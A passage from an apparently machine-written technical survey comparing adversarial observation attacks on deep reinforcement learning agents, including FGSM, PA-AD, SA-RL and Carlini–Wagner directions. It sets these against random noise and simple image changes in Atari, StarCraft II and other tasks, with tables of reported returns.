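| MaxDiff | Move the action probabilities as far as possible from their original values |

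For each type, the paper proves that some decision problem exists in which pursuing the goal perfectly can fail to minimise the return.

MaxWorst can fail to find the most harmful perturbation even when there is only one decision. Suppose three actions earn 10, 5 and 0, the agent takes them with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a perturbation can add 20 percentage points to the probability of the worst action. Taking those points from the best action lowers the average reward from 7.5 to 5.5, while taking them from the second-best lowers it only to 6.5. MaxWorst scores the two perturbations equally, but MinQ selects the more harmful one.

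The paper treats MaxWorst and MinQ as equivalent for deterministic agents. They are equivalent only if some allowed perturbation makes the worst action rank first. Otherwise, MinQ still searches for the lowest-valued reachable action, while MaxWorst does not distinguish among the reachable actions.

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to account for future steps. In the formulation of *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), the attacker sees the true state, chooses as its action the observation that the agent receives, and earns the negative of the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) introduced a method of this kind, which *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls SA-RL. To attack an Atari agent, SA-RL has to learn to output a whole perturbed image.

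*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduces PA-AD, an attack with two parts. Against a DQN, the first part learns which action the agent should take next to reduce its long-run reward, and the second uses FGSM to compute a perturbation aimed at that action. This makes the learning problem much smaller, because the first part chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting thousands of pixels. In theory, PA-AD's best solution is the strongest possible attack within the budget. That result assumes the optimal perturbation is found at each step, but the experiments used a single FGSM step.

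The table gives average returns of DQN agents over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | ε | Clean | MinBest | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
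| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |

MinQ, which follows Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient attack, did less damage than MinBest in six of the seven games, even though it took ten gradient steps per perturbation to MinBest's one. The exception was RoadRunner, where MinQ's results varied widely between episodes.

The small budgets probably explain much of this. They ranged from a twentieth to a quarter of a grey level per pixel, which may often be enough to make a DQN choose its second-best action but not its worst. A perturbation too small to produce the action it targets can leave the DQN's choice unchanged. The experiment recorded returns, not how often each action occurred, so its results can't confirm this explanation.

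PA-AD produced the lowest return in all seven games, and also in all six games with A2C agents. Like MinQ, it aims at particular actions, so targeting alone does not explain MinQ's weakness. PA-AD learns from the results of its own attacks, which lets it favour targets that are both harmful and achievable. Its advantage was sometimes small. In Seaquest, MinBest with momentum reduced the DQN's return to 2,337, compared with 2,304 for PA-AD. SA-RL had little effect in most of these games because it had not learned a good attack in the same number of training steps.

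### Imitating a policy trained to lose

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) presents a different way to look beyond the current step. It uses a grid to illustrate the problem. The paths to a reward of +1 and a penalty of −1 pass through the same square and leave it in the same direction. An attack that always pushes the agent away from its best action makes it less likely to take that direction, and therefore less likely to reach the penalty.

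In their attack, the attacker first trains a separate policy to earn as little reward as possible in the same game. The attacker then uses PGD to perturb each observation so that the agent's action probabilities match those of the losing policy. The attack therefore assumes that the agent will play as badly as possible after the current step, instead of assuming that it will play normally. In the left-or-right example, a losing policy goes left at the first step and makes the worse choice at the second, so an agent that imitates it earns 0.

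The table shows average returns of DQN agents under three attacks, each using ten steps of PGD:

| Game | Clean | Away from the best action | Towards the lowest Q-value | Towards the losing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 210 | 158 | 14 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −21.0 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 172 | 96 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 211 | 150 | 7 |

In Qiaoben and colleagues' experiments, aiming at the action with the lowest Q-value did more damage than the non-targeted attack in three of the four games, the opposite of the pattern in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* The perturbation budgets may explain the difference. Qiaoben and colleagues used values of ε from 0.004 to 0.014, or about one to four grey levels, and their ε for Pong was 20 times the value in the other paper. A larger perturbation is more likely to be able to make the policy choose the worst action. However,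 each of their averages comes from only five episodes, so the smaller differences between attacks are uncertain.

The two-stage attack depends heavily on how well the optimiser can make the policy take a chosen action. The attack reduced the BeamRider return only to 308 when it used a single FGSM step instead of PGD, compared with 189 for the non-targeted attack and 134 for the lowest-Q attack. In Qbert, it did no better than the lowest-Q attack. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's finding that FGSM easily changes a photograph's label but rarely changes it to a chosen one.

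Qiaoben and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attacked agent's return, but that limit is close to the minimum only if the agent's action probabilities nearly match the losing policy's in every state, which a small perturbation budget may not allow. The losing policy's training also doesn't account for which actions a perturbation can induce, so the policy may lead the agent towards a state where the attack needs an action it can't produce. PA-AD avoids this problem by learning from the attacked agent's actual behavior. The two methods' Atari results come from different agents, budgets and norms, so they don't show which method is stronger at the same perturbation size.

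## Random noise and FGSM compared in experiments

In most experiments, FGSM does far more damage than random noise of the same size, at least when the agent sees a whole screen. The difference is likely to be smaller when the agent observes only a few numbers. It nearly vanished in one set of experiments where the attacker had to compute gradients on an imitation of the agent.

### Pong on small frames

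In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) trained an A3C agent on Pong until it consistently got the best possible score. They shrank each frame to 42 by 42 grey pixels, which gave the agent 1,764 input numbers, a sixteenth as many as the standard Atari input. Then they perturbed every frame, either with FGSM or with noise that raised each pixel by a random amount between 0 and a maximum β.

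Random noise with β up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent's play, while β of 0.05 or more severely damaged it. FGSM succeeded at both plotted perturbation sizes, 0.001 and 0.005.

Kos and Song call FGSM "an order of magnitude" more effective than noise in their introduction and "orders of magnitude" more effective in their results. Their figures support "an order of magnitude". Noise began to do serious harm somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05, which is 20 to 50 times the smaller FGSM step of 0.001. To be 100 times as effective as noise, FGSM would have to succeed at 0.0005 or less, and they report no test that small. The Pong DQN in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* was that fragile, and other agents may be too.

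The factor of 20 to 50 compares the largest change that each method can make to a pixel, but the noise in the experiment was never negative, so it brightened the image by β/2 on average. At β = 0.05, that is about six grey levels, if pixels run from 0 to 1. This brightening makes up three quarters of the noise's squared length, and it doesn't average out over the game because it stays the same from frame to frame. If the network responds to overall brightness, some of the damage at β = 0.05 came from the brightening and not from the randomness. Noise centred on zero might then have to be larger to do the same harm, which would make FGSM's advantage over it greater than a factor of 20 to 50.

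The second is that comparing ε with β overstates FGSM's advantage, because the two kinds of perturbation differ in l2 length. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while the noise moves most pixels by much less than β. The noise's l2 length is about 0.48 at β = 0.02 and 1.21 at β = 0.05, compared with 0.042 for FGSM at ε = 0.001. Measured by l2 length, FGSM's advantage falls to a factor of between 12 and 29.

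The linear model predicts a difference of about this size. With 1,764 normally distributed weights, noise of this kind should change the action in 1 percent of cases when β is about 25 times the smallest FGSM step that changes it, and in 16 percent when β is about 58 times that step. On a standard Atari input, both multiples would be four times as large.

### A map of the actions around one frame

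Kos and Song also mapped the actions that their policy takes near a single Pong frame. Each point on the map is the original frame plus some amount of the FGSM direction (horizontal axis) and some amount of a fixed random direction at right angles to it (vertical axis). Because A3C samples its actions, they sampled seven actions at each point and coloured the point by the most common one.

The map was fragmented, and small changes to the frame often led to a different action. Some of these action changes make no difference in play, because Pong's six actions have only three effects on the paddle, which moves up, moves down or stays still. If each effect belongs to two actions, one in five random switches between actions changes nothing in the game. An action-change rate measured in Pong can therefore overstate how often a perturbation changes what the paddle does. Kos and Song redrew the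 map with one colour per effect, and it was still fragmented.

Some of the fragmentation may come from the sampling. Suppose the policy chose "up" with 60 percent probability and "down" with 40 percent everywhere on the map. The most common action in seven samples would be "down" at 29 percent of points, so the map would look speckled even though the probabilities were the same everywhere. With probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, this would happen at only about 3 points in 1,000. Colouring each point by the policy's most probable action would have avoided the problem. As drawn, the maps are weak evidence that the policy's boundaries differ from the nearly flat ones researchers have measured in image classifiers.

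### Which frames to perturb

In three further tests with ε = 0.001, Kos and Song varied when they applied FGSM:

| Timing | Result |
|---|---|
| Perturb every tenth frame and leave the others clean | Not very effective |
| Compute a perturbation every tenth frame and reuse it until the next | As effective as a new perturbation for every frame |
| Perturb only when the agent's value estimate exceeds 1.4 | Very effective |

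The first and third methods perturbed about the same number of frames, 125 and 120 per episode. The third did much more damage because it perturbed frames with high value estimates, which in Pong mean that the agent is close to scoring. Lin and colleagues also perturbed only selected steps, a quarter of the total, but chose them by how strongly the agent preferred one action.

Reuse probably works because a Pong screen changes little over ten frames, so a direction that lowers the best action's score in one frame still lowers it in the next few. Tekgul and Marchal averaged the gradients from many states, took the sign of the average, and added the resulting pattern to every state. With ε = 0.01, this fixed pattern reduced a DQN's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0.5 in Freeway. FGSM, computed separately for each state, reduced the scores to −21 and 0. A perturbation can do great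 harm without being tailored to the current screen, but it must have a direction that the network is sensitive to, and a random pattern on a large screen rarely has one.

Tekgul and Marchal also tested random noise on DQN, PPO and A2C agents, which they trained on Pong, Breakout and Freeway with the standard input of 28,224 numbers. They averaged each result over ten games. Noise with ε up to 0.01 caused no significant drop in return, while FGSM reduced the return by up to 100 percent and was the most effective method they tried. They didn't test larger values of ε, so the experiment doesn't show how much noise these agents can withstand.

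### A delivery vehicle with seven inputs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, attacked a DQN agent that manages the energy of an electric delivery vehicle whose small engine can recharge the battery. The agent observes only seven numbers, all scaled to between 0 and 1: the time and distance travelled, the battery charge, the fuel used, two position coordinates and its current estimate of the trip's length. Its five actions change that estimate by −10, −5, 0, +5 or +10. A higher estimate makes the engine burn more fuel to charge the battery.

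The agent loses reward for running the engine, and loses it 60 times as fast while the battery is below 10 percent. Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 52 recorded trips of 38 to 57 miles. They ran sign noise and uniform noise ten times each at every perturbation budget.

Sign noise allows an unusually fair comparison with FGSM because it changes every input by the same amount, so the two perturbations have the same size in every norm and differ only in direction. At the same ε, FGSM and its l2 and l1 versions all lowered the average score much more than either kind of noise did. The l1 version usually lowered it the most, but it puts the whole budget into one input. At ε = 0.05, it shifts that input by 0.35, more than a third of its range, which makes the change easy to detect.

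Such a clear difference is surprising for so few inputs. In the linear model, noise on seven inputs needs to be at most 2.6 times as large as the FGSM step for its typical effect to equal the margin. One possible reason is that each of this agent's actions raises or lowers a running estimate. Random errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a perturbation that keeps pushing the agent away from its best action can move the estimate steadily in the wrong direction.

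On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the l2 version of the gradient-based perturbation with ε = 0.05 made the vehicle burn 2.65 litres. A 50-mile trip needed some fuel near the end, so the agent should have raised its estimate. But under FGSM with ε = 0.02, it lowered the estimate.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the five Q-values before and after the perturbation for one state from each trip. In the state from the shorter trip, the agent originally had a clear order of preference, with the action −10 at the top. After the perturbation, the Q-values were so close together that the order was hard to make out. In the state from the longer trip, all five Q-values were originally very low, and the action +10 had the highest. The perturbation changed the values considerably, and Wang and colleagues write that the new ranking "seems random".

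A perturbation just large enough to change the action would usually have moved the agent from +10 to the action with the nearest decision boundary. These perturbations were apparently large enough to go well past that boundary and also change how the policy ranked the other actions. A non-targeted perturbation this large can produce a very bad action by chance. Two states are too few to show how often this happens, and Wang and colleagues report scores rather than action frequencies.

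They also estimated the gradient from queries, as Pan and colleagues did. This took only 14 queries per state and worked almost as well as using the exact gradient. Perturbations computed on a separately trained network were weaker, but most still did more damage than noise.

### When noise does as much harm

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, found that random noise and gradient methods reduced the agent's score by almost the same amount. Their attacker could only watch the agent play, so they trained a second network on recorded games to predict the agent's actions, computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on that network, and applied them to the real agent. They compared these perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same l2 length in cart-pole, Pong and Space Invaders, with 20 runs per result.

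In cart-pole, FGSM and PGD changed the agent's action more often than noise did, but reduced its reward by a similar amount. The methods also performed similarly in the two Atari games. A perturbation of length 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, while the Space Invaders agent failed only at lengths of at least 4.0. These lengths correspond to changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel when spread evenly over the 7,056 pixels of the newest frame. Zhao and colleagues conclude that random noise should be the baseline for any attack on such agents.

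FGSM and PGD most likely did poorly in the Atari games because they used gradients from an imitation network instead of the agent's own. The imitation network predicted 97 percent of the Pong agent's actions correctly, but two networks can choose the same actions and still have very different gradients. In the linear model, if the signs of the two gradients agree on fewer than 51 percent of the pixels, an FGSM step using the imitation network's gradient has no more effect than a typical sample of random noise. The attack may also lead the agent into situations missing from the imitation network's training data, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. In cart-pole, which has only four inputs, noise should be nearly as effective as a gradient step anyway, and Pattanaik and colleagues' selected noise did more damage there than FGSM.

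The borrowed gradient doesn't explain why noise itself did so much harm in Pong. Tekgul and Marchal found that noise of about the same size per pixel had no significant effect on a Pong DQN, even though they perturbed all four frames of the input. The agents were trained separately with different software, and some may tolerate noise better than others. An experiment comparing noise with FGSM therefore has to test both on the same agent.

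### Agents that neither noise nor FGSM can move

A poorly trained agent may resist both kinds of perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2024) trained A3C and PPO agents to command military units in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent observes a 256-by-256-pixel map and 287 other numbers. It can order a group of units to do nothing or to attack one of nine areas.

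FGSM with ε between 0.05 and 0.1 sharply reduced the reward of most of the agents. At one moment in a battle, for example, it changed a PPO agent's most likely order from attacking the bottom centre of the map to attacking the right centre, where there were no enemies. But one A3C agent, which had never learned to play well, kept most of its reward, and nearly all of its actions stayed the same. Dabholkar and colleagues stopped training one PPO agent early, and it behaved similarly.

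To find out why, Dabholkar and colleagues sampled 10,000 random perturbations with ε = 0.1 around one observation and computed FGSM's loss for each. For the two weak agents, the loss was usually close to zero, so random noise didn't change their actions either. The researchers conclude that these policies are flat, meaning they give the same output for all nearby inputs.

However, FGSM has hardly any gradient to follow when its loss is near zero, so it may have missed harmful perturbations nearby. An attack based on the margin between scores could have shown whether FGSM missed them or there were none to find.

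### The comparisons side by side

The table includes Pan and colleagues' test on the racing simulator TORCS, where the unperturbed agent earned a reward of 571. All other entries come from the experiments above.

| Study | Agent and task | Inputs perturbed | Norm and budget | Outcome with noise | Outcome with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song | A3C, Pong | 1,764 | l-infinity; noise 0.02 and 0.05, FGSM 0.001 and 0.005 | Little harm at 0.02, severe at 0.05 | Succeeded at both sizes |
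| Tekgul and Marchal | DQN, PPO and A2C, three Atari games | 28,224 | l-infinity, up to 0.01 | No significant drop | Return down by up to 100% |
| Pan and colleagues | DQN, TORCS | 7,056 | l-infinity, 0.05 | No harm | Reward of 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | DQN, delivery vehicle | 7 | l-infinity, equal ε | Smaller loss of score | Much larger loss of score |
| Zhao and colleagues | DQN, Pong | 7,056 | l2, equal length | Similar to FGSM | Failure at about 0.8, with a borrowed gradient |
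| Zhao and colleagues | DQN, A2C and Rainbow (an extended DQN), cart-pole | 4 | l2, equal length | Fewer actions changed | More actions changed, similar reward |
| Dabholkar and colleagues | Weak A3C agent, StarCraft II | About 65,800 | l-infinity, 0.1 | Loss usually near zero | Almost no actions changed |

Only the cart-pole experiment measured how often noise and FGSM each changed the action. The others compared scores or, in StarCraft II, the loss under noise. None of them reported how often noise and FGSM each led to the worst action.

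### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of agents with discrete actions rarely measure the effect of noise alone. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested teams of StarCraft II agents against both FGSM and a random baseline. But the random baseline disturbs the agents' actions as well as their observations, so any drop in performance could come from either.

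*Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) reports how often FGSM changed the actions of agents that adjust radiotherapy plans. It applied one perturbation to each of 30 plans at each budget:

| Agent | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 30% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Actor-critic | 0% | 3.3% | 53.3% |

The DQN was far easier to disturb, as in Huang and colleagues' Atari experiments. Its rate fell slightly at the largest budget, as it would if a few steps overshot the region where the action changes, but the drop was only two plans out of 30.

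Mohan and colleagues left noise out of their list of attacks but used it as a defence, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 after the attack. Their results therefore give an indirect measure of the harm that noise does. The numbers are the return of a DQN agent, averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, as a share of its clean return:

| Attack | Spacecraft landing (8 inputs) | With noise added | Highway driving (25 inputs) | With noise added |
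|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| PGD | 0.848 | 0.804 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Attack on the two most influential inputs | 0.920 | 0.813 | 1.001 | 0.998 |

In the landing task, the noise reduced the agent's return by another 4 to 11 percent of its clean value, compared with a 21 percent reduction from FGSM alone. The noise vector was also less than half as long as the average FGSM perturbation. This fits the prediction that noise and gradient steps differ much less when there are few inputs. However, the noise was added to observations that an attack had already changed, so this isn't a clean test of the prediction. In the highway task, neither noise nor FGSM did much harm, so their effect depends on the task as well as the number of inputs.

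The very small perturbations that worked against Kos and Song's agent may not work against newer kinds of agents. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which chooses its actions from an internal memory that it updates with each frame, on Pong and two other tasks with colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. They used a budget of 24/255 (0.094), 94 times the FGSM step that worked for Kos and Song in 2017, because much smaller perturbations barely affected the agent.

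They suggest that the agent's memory smooths out brief disturbances, which weakens both isolated pixel noise and gradient perturbations computed separately for each frame. Their attack builds every perturbation from the same 32 patterns and changes the mixture gradually, so it keeps pushing the memory in a similar direction.

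## Random noise and Carlini–Wagner directions compared at equal length

A perturbation along a Carlini–Wagner direction can ruin an Atari agent's score even when random noise of the same length barely affects it. In a 2022 study of shared adversarial features, Korkmaz compared the two in six games and recorded which actions the perturbed agent took. The results also show that the harm depends on more than how often the action changes. In some games, pushing the agent towards the same action in every state lowers its score more than causing a different mistake in each state.

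### High-sensitivity directions

Korkmaz first considers calling a direction sensitive if a small step along it changes the policy's action and a random step of the same length almost never does. But a changed action doesn't necessarily hurt the agent, so the final definition uses the return instead. A direction v is a high-sensitivity direction if, for some step size ε, two conditions hold:

- Adding εv to every observation greatly reduces the expected return.
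- Adding εr leaves the expected return about the same, where r is a random direction with the same length as v.

Korkmaz proves that such directions exist for a linear policy, which scores each action a by a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight vector w_a. The proof assumes that the weight vectors have similar lengths and don't overlap too much, and that the best action's margins stay within fixed limits. It also assumes that one action, b, earns no reward in many of the states where the agent normally collects its reward. Adding a large enough multiple of w_b to the observation then makes b the top action in all of those states. A random vector of the same length is nearly at right angles to every weight vector, so its chance of changing the action falls exponentially with the number of inputs.

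For example, suppose the weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and b's score is 0.1 below the best action's. Adding 0.2 times w_b raises b's score by 0.2, which makes it the highest. Random noise of length 0.2, spread over the 28,224 inputs of an Atari screen, changes the gap between the two scores by an amount with a standard deviation of only 0.0017. The noise would have to reduce the gap by about 59 standard deviations to change the action to b.

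In a linear policy, a direction that works in one state also works in the others, because the weights are the same in every state. A Carlini–Wagner direction that switches the action from a to b raises b's score and lowers a's. If the weight vectors are at right angles, it doesn't change the other scores, so a long enough step makes b the top action in every state. A deep network's gradients vary between states, so only an experiment can show how well a direction found in one state works in others.

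### Results in six games

Korkmaz trained double DQN agents and averaged each result over ten episodes. The directions came from the Carlini–Wagner method and its sparser variant, the elastic-net attack. Korkmaz rescaled every perturbation to a length at which Gaussian noise had little effect on the return.

The experiment used each kind of direction in three ways:

- New: compute a direction in every state and apply it there.
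- Reused: compute one direction in a random state, then add it to every state of a different episode.
- Borrowed: compute one direction in a random state of another game, then add it to every state of this one.

The table gives the impact, where 0 corresponds to the clean score and 1 to the score from always taking the worst action. The last column is the plain average over the six games.

| Perturbation | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong | Average |
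|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| Carlini–Wagner, new | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.60 |
| Carlini–Wagner, reused | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner, borrowed | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 | 0.38 |
| Elastic-net, new | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 | 0.69 |
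| Elastic-net, reused | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 | 0.81 |
| Elastic-net, borrowed | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 | 0.75 |

Korkmaz chose the length to make noise look harmless, so the experiment's finding is how much damage the other directions do at that length, not the low impact of noise. The experiment also doesn't show how the effect of noise grows with length, and the growth can be steep. In the linear model, if noise of some length changes 1 percent of actions, doubling the length changes 12 percent and tripling it changes 22 percent. Korkmaz doesn't report the lengths, so readers can't compare them with the noise levels that other experiments found harmful.

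New Carlini–Wagner directions did far more damage than noise in five games, but no more than noise in JamesBond. The perturbations in JamesBond did change the agent's actions, but those changes evidently did little harm.

When the methods computed a new direction for every state, each had the higher impact in three games. With a reused direction, the elastic-net attack did at least as well as Carlini–Wagner in every game and much better in BankHeist and JamesBond. The flat-boundary model can't explain this advantage, because it implies that, in every state, the Carlini–Wagner direction lowers the margin as much as any perturbation of the same length can. Either the boundaries bend over these distances, or the two methods push the agent towards actions that differ in how harmful they are. Korkmaz doesn't test these possibilities.

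### Counting which actions replace which

Korkmaz also counted the agent's actions under reused and borrowed elastic-net directions, using four statistics:

| Statistic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_base(a) | Share of states in a clean episode in which the agent takes action a |
| P_shift(a) | Share of states in a perturbed episode in which the agent takes action a |
| P_shift(a, b) | Share of states in a perturbed episode in which the agent would have taken a but takes b |
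| P_control(a) | Share of states in a perturbed episode in which the agent would have taken a without the perturbation |

P_control(a) is the sum of P_shift(a, b) over all b, including b = a. It separates a perturbation's effect on which action the agent chooses in a given state from its effect on which states the agent reaches. Suppose an agent moves left in 50 percent of the states of a clean episode. In a perturbed episode, it moves left in 10 percent of the states but would have moved left in 80 percent of them without the perturbation. The share of left moves differs by 40 percentage points between the two episodes, but the perturbation lowered it by 70 points in the states the agent visited. The 30-point difference arises because the perturbed agent reached states where it would normally choose left more often.

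In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, P_control and P_base were similar, so the perturbed agent met situations that called for roughly the usual mix of actions. The two were not similar in the other three games.

Even P_control and P_shift(a) together can miss changes in action. If an agent would go left in half of the states and right in the rest, and a perturbation swaps the two every time, both statistics stay at 50 percent although every action has changed. Only P_shift(a, b) shows the swap, and its sum over all pairs in which a and b differ is the action-change rate.

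Korkmaz took all the changed choices in each game and calculated what share of them went to one particular action or type of action:

| Game | Replacement action | Share of changed choices |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | Action 1 | 70.8% |
| BankHeist | Action 16 | 38.0% |
| JamesBond | Action 12 | 34.5% |
| RoadRunner | Actions 4 and 12, which both move the player left | 27.9% |
| TimePilot | Action 1 | 18.5% |

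RoadRunner has 18 actions, so an even spread of the changed choices over the alternatives would have given the two leftward actions at most 12 percent of them. Their actual share was more than twice that. TimePilot's figure is weaker evidence that the perturbations push choices toward the same actions, because with ten actions an even spread would already give each alternative 11 percent.

The action changes behind these shares differed between games. In JamesBond, the perturbation turned many different original actions into action 12, as the linear model predicts for a reused direction. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, it most often changed one particular action into one other.

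When a direction pushes the policy toward the same action in different states, Korkmaz takes this as evidence that the direction corresponds to a "non-robust feature", a pattern that helps the network choose an action but that a tiny change to the screen can create or erase. A direction without this consistent effect could still correspond to such a feature, because the same feature might lead the network to choose different actions in different states.

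The percentages are shares of the changed choices, not of all states, so they don't show how often the action changed. They also don't show how the replacement action ranked by Q-value. In JamesBond, for example, action 12 could have had the second-highest Q-value in most states, the lowest, or one in between.

### When a steady push costs more

In JamesBond, a single reused elastic-net direction had about six times the impact of new ones, because it steadily pushed the agent towards action 12 and kept it from clearing obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent similarly got stuck in one state because the perturbation kept producing the same action, when almost any other would probably have let it leave.

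Agents with the same action-change rate can end up at very different distances from where they started, because mistakes in different directions can partly undo each other. An agent that makes 100 wrong moves of one step each, left or right at random, typically ends up about 10 steps from its starting point. If all 100 moves are to the left, it ends up 100 steps away.

Reusing one direction doesn't always do more damage than computing new ones, though. In TimePilot, the impact of the elastic-net attack fell from 0.82 with new directions to 0.52 with a reused one. When Korkmaz reused a Carlini–Wagner direction, the attack lost most of its effect in BankHeist and had no measurable effect in JamesBond. To do damage, a reused direction has to keep changing the action in new states, and the action it favours has to harm the policy's performance.

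### Directions that carry over to other games

Perhaps the strangest result is that a direction computed in one game can do more damage in a second game than a direction computed in the second game itself. In JamesBond, an elastic-net direction from another game had an impact of 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a direction computed in JamesBond. Korkmaz tried directions from each game in every other game, and in half of the games at least one direction from elsewhere did about as much damage as the game's own, or more. RoadRunner stood out because directions computed there harmed agents in other games, and directions from other games harmed the RoadRunner agent.

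Carlini–Wagner directions transferred less reliably between policies. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, directions computed for one policy had impacts of 0.02 to 0.04 on another, no greater than those of Gaussian noise, though such directions can be extremely harmful to the policy they were computed for.

To test whether a direction depends on the network's design, Korkmaz also computed directions on one version of double DQN and applied them to Pong agents trained with four versions, including the original. Gaussian noise had impacts between 0.002 and 0.075. A direction from Pong had an impact of 1.0 on all four agents, and a direction from another game had impacts between 0.966 and 0.995. However, Pong is an easy test because even random play scores close to the minimum.

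Korkmaz concludes that the sensitive directions depend more on the game than on the particular agent, and that agents in different games learn related non-robust features. The comparison with Gaussian noise supports part of this, since it shows that not every pattern of the same length has the same effect. It doesn't show whether the shared cause lies in the games or in what the agents have in common, such as similar networks and the same screen processing. A structured pattern of equal length that didn't come from a trained network would have been a useful additional control.

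### Blur, rotation and brightness

Some changes to the screen are neither random nor based on a gradient. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied six of them to double DQN agents in five games:

- Brightness and contrast: multiply every pixel by α and add β.
- Blur: replace each pixel with the median of the 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 square around it.
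- Rotation: turn the screen by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
- Shift: move the screen by one or two pixels horizontally, vertically or both.
- Compression: add the artefacts that appear when image compression discards fine detail.
- Perspective: distort the screen so that its corners move by at most one to three pixels.

None of these requires access to the agent's network, although Korkmaz chose different settings for each game. The study used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare them with Carlini–Wagner perturbations. LPIPS runs both images through an image-recognition network and compares the activity in several of its layers, so identical images have a distance of 0.

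Each cell gives the impact, averaged over ten runs, followed by the LPIPS distance. Unlike the 2022 study, this one calculates impact from a fixed minimum score for each game, not from the score of an agent that always takes the worst action.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.982 / 0.07 | 0.451 / 0.26 | 0.995 / 0.61 | 0.928 / 0.27 | 0.567 / 0.13 |
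| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 / 0.03 | 0.913 / 0.01 | 1.000 / 0.22 | 0.951 / 0.21 | 0.663 / 0.10 |
| Blur | 0.979 / 0.17 | 0.635 / 0.07 | 1.000 / 0.04 | 0.946 / 0.14 | 0.589 / 0.20 |
| Rotation | 0.997 / 0.05 | 0.635 / 0.03 | 0.990 / 0.10 | 0.942 / 0.04 | 0.581 / 0.10 |
| Shift | 0.985 / 0.05 | 0.865 / 0.07 | 1.000 / 0.25 | 0.935 / 0.09 | 0.623 / 0.12 |
| Compression | 0.980 / 0.02 | 0.884 / 0.13 | 0.962 / 0.25 | 0.803 / 0.23 | 0.578 / 0.16 |
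| Perspective | 0.998 / 0.04 | 0.865 / 0.01 | 0.996 / 0.01 | 0.968 / 0.04 | 0.624 / 0.04 |

The simple changes had a higher impact than Carlini–Wagner in 24 of the 30 comparisons and a smaller LPIPS distance in 27. Many of the differences in impact are well within the margin of error. In TimePilot, for example, all seven impacts lie between 0.57 and 0.66, with standard errors of 0.15 to 0.27. Korkmaz concludes that harmful directions are abundant and that an attacker doesn't need gradients to find them.

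These changes are very large by the usual norms, so the harm they do may not conflict with the finding that random noise is nearly harmless. Shifting a thin white line on a black background by one pixel turns some pixels from white to black and others from black to white, the biggest change a pixel can undergo. In Riverraid, α was 2.4 and β was −275. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as these settings suggest, and the program sets negative results to 0, every pixel with a value below about 115 turns black. The experiment didn't include random noise of the same l2 length, which might have done just as much harm.

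Brightening the whole image by between 3.1 and 20 grey levels had a negligible effect on an ordinarily trained agent, which suggests that a regular pattern isn't necessarily harmful. This fits the linear model, in which the effects of a uniform change largely cancel. The same brightening ruined the performance of an agent trained to resist small perturbations.

The changes also affect different levels of detail. Carlini–Wagner perturbations add fine detail to the screen, compression removes it, and changes to brightness or perspective mostly affect broad patterns of light and dark. An agent's resistance to one kind of change is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the others.

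### A second test of the same changes

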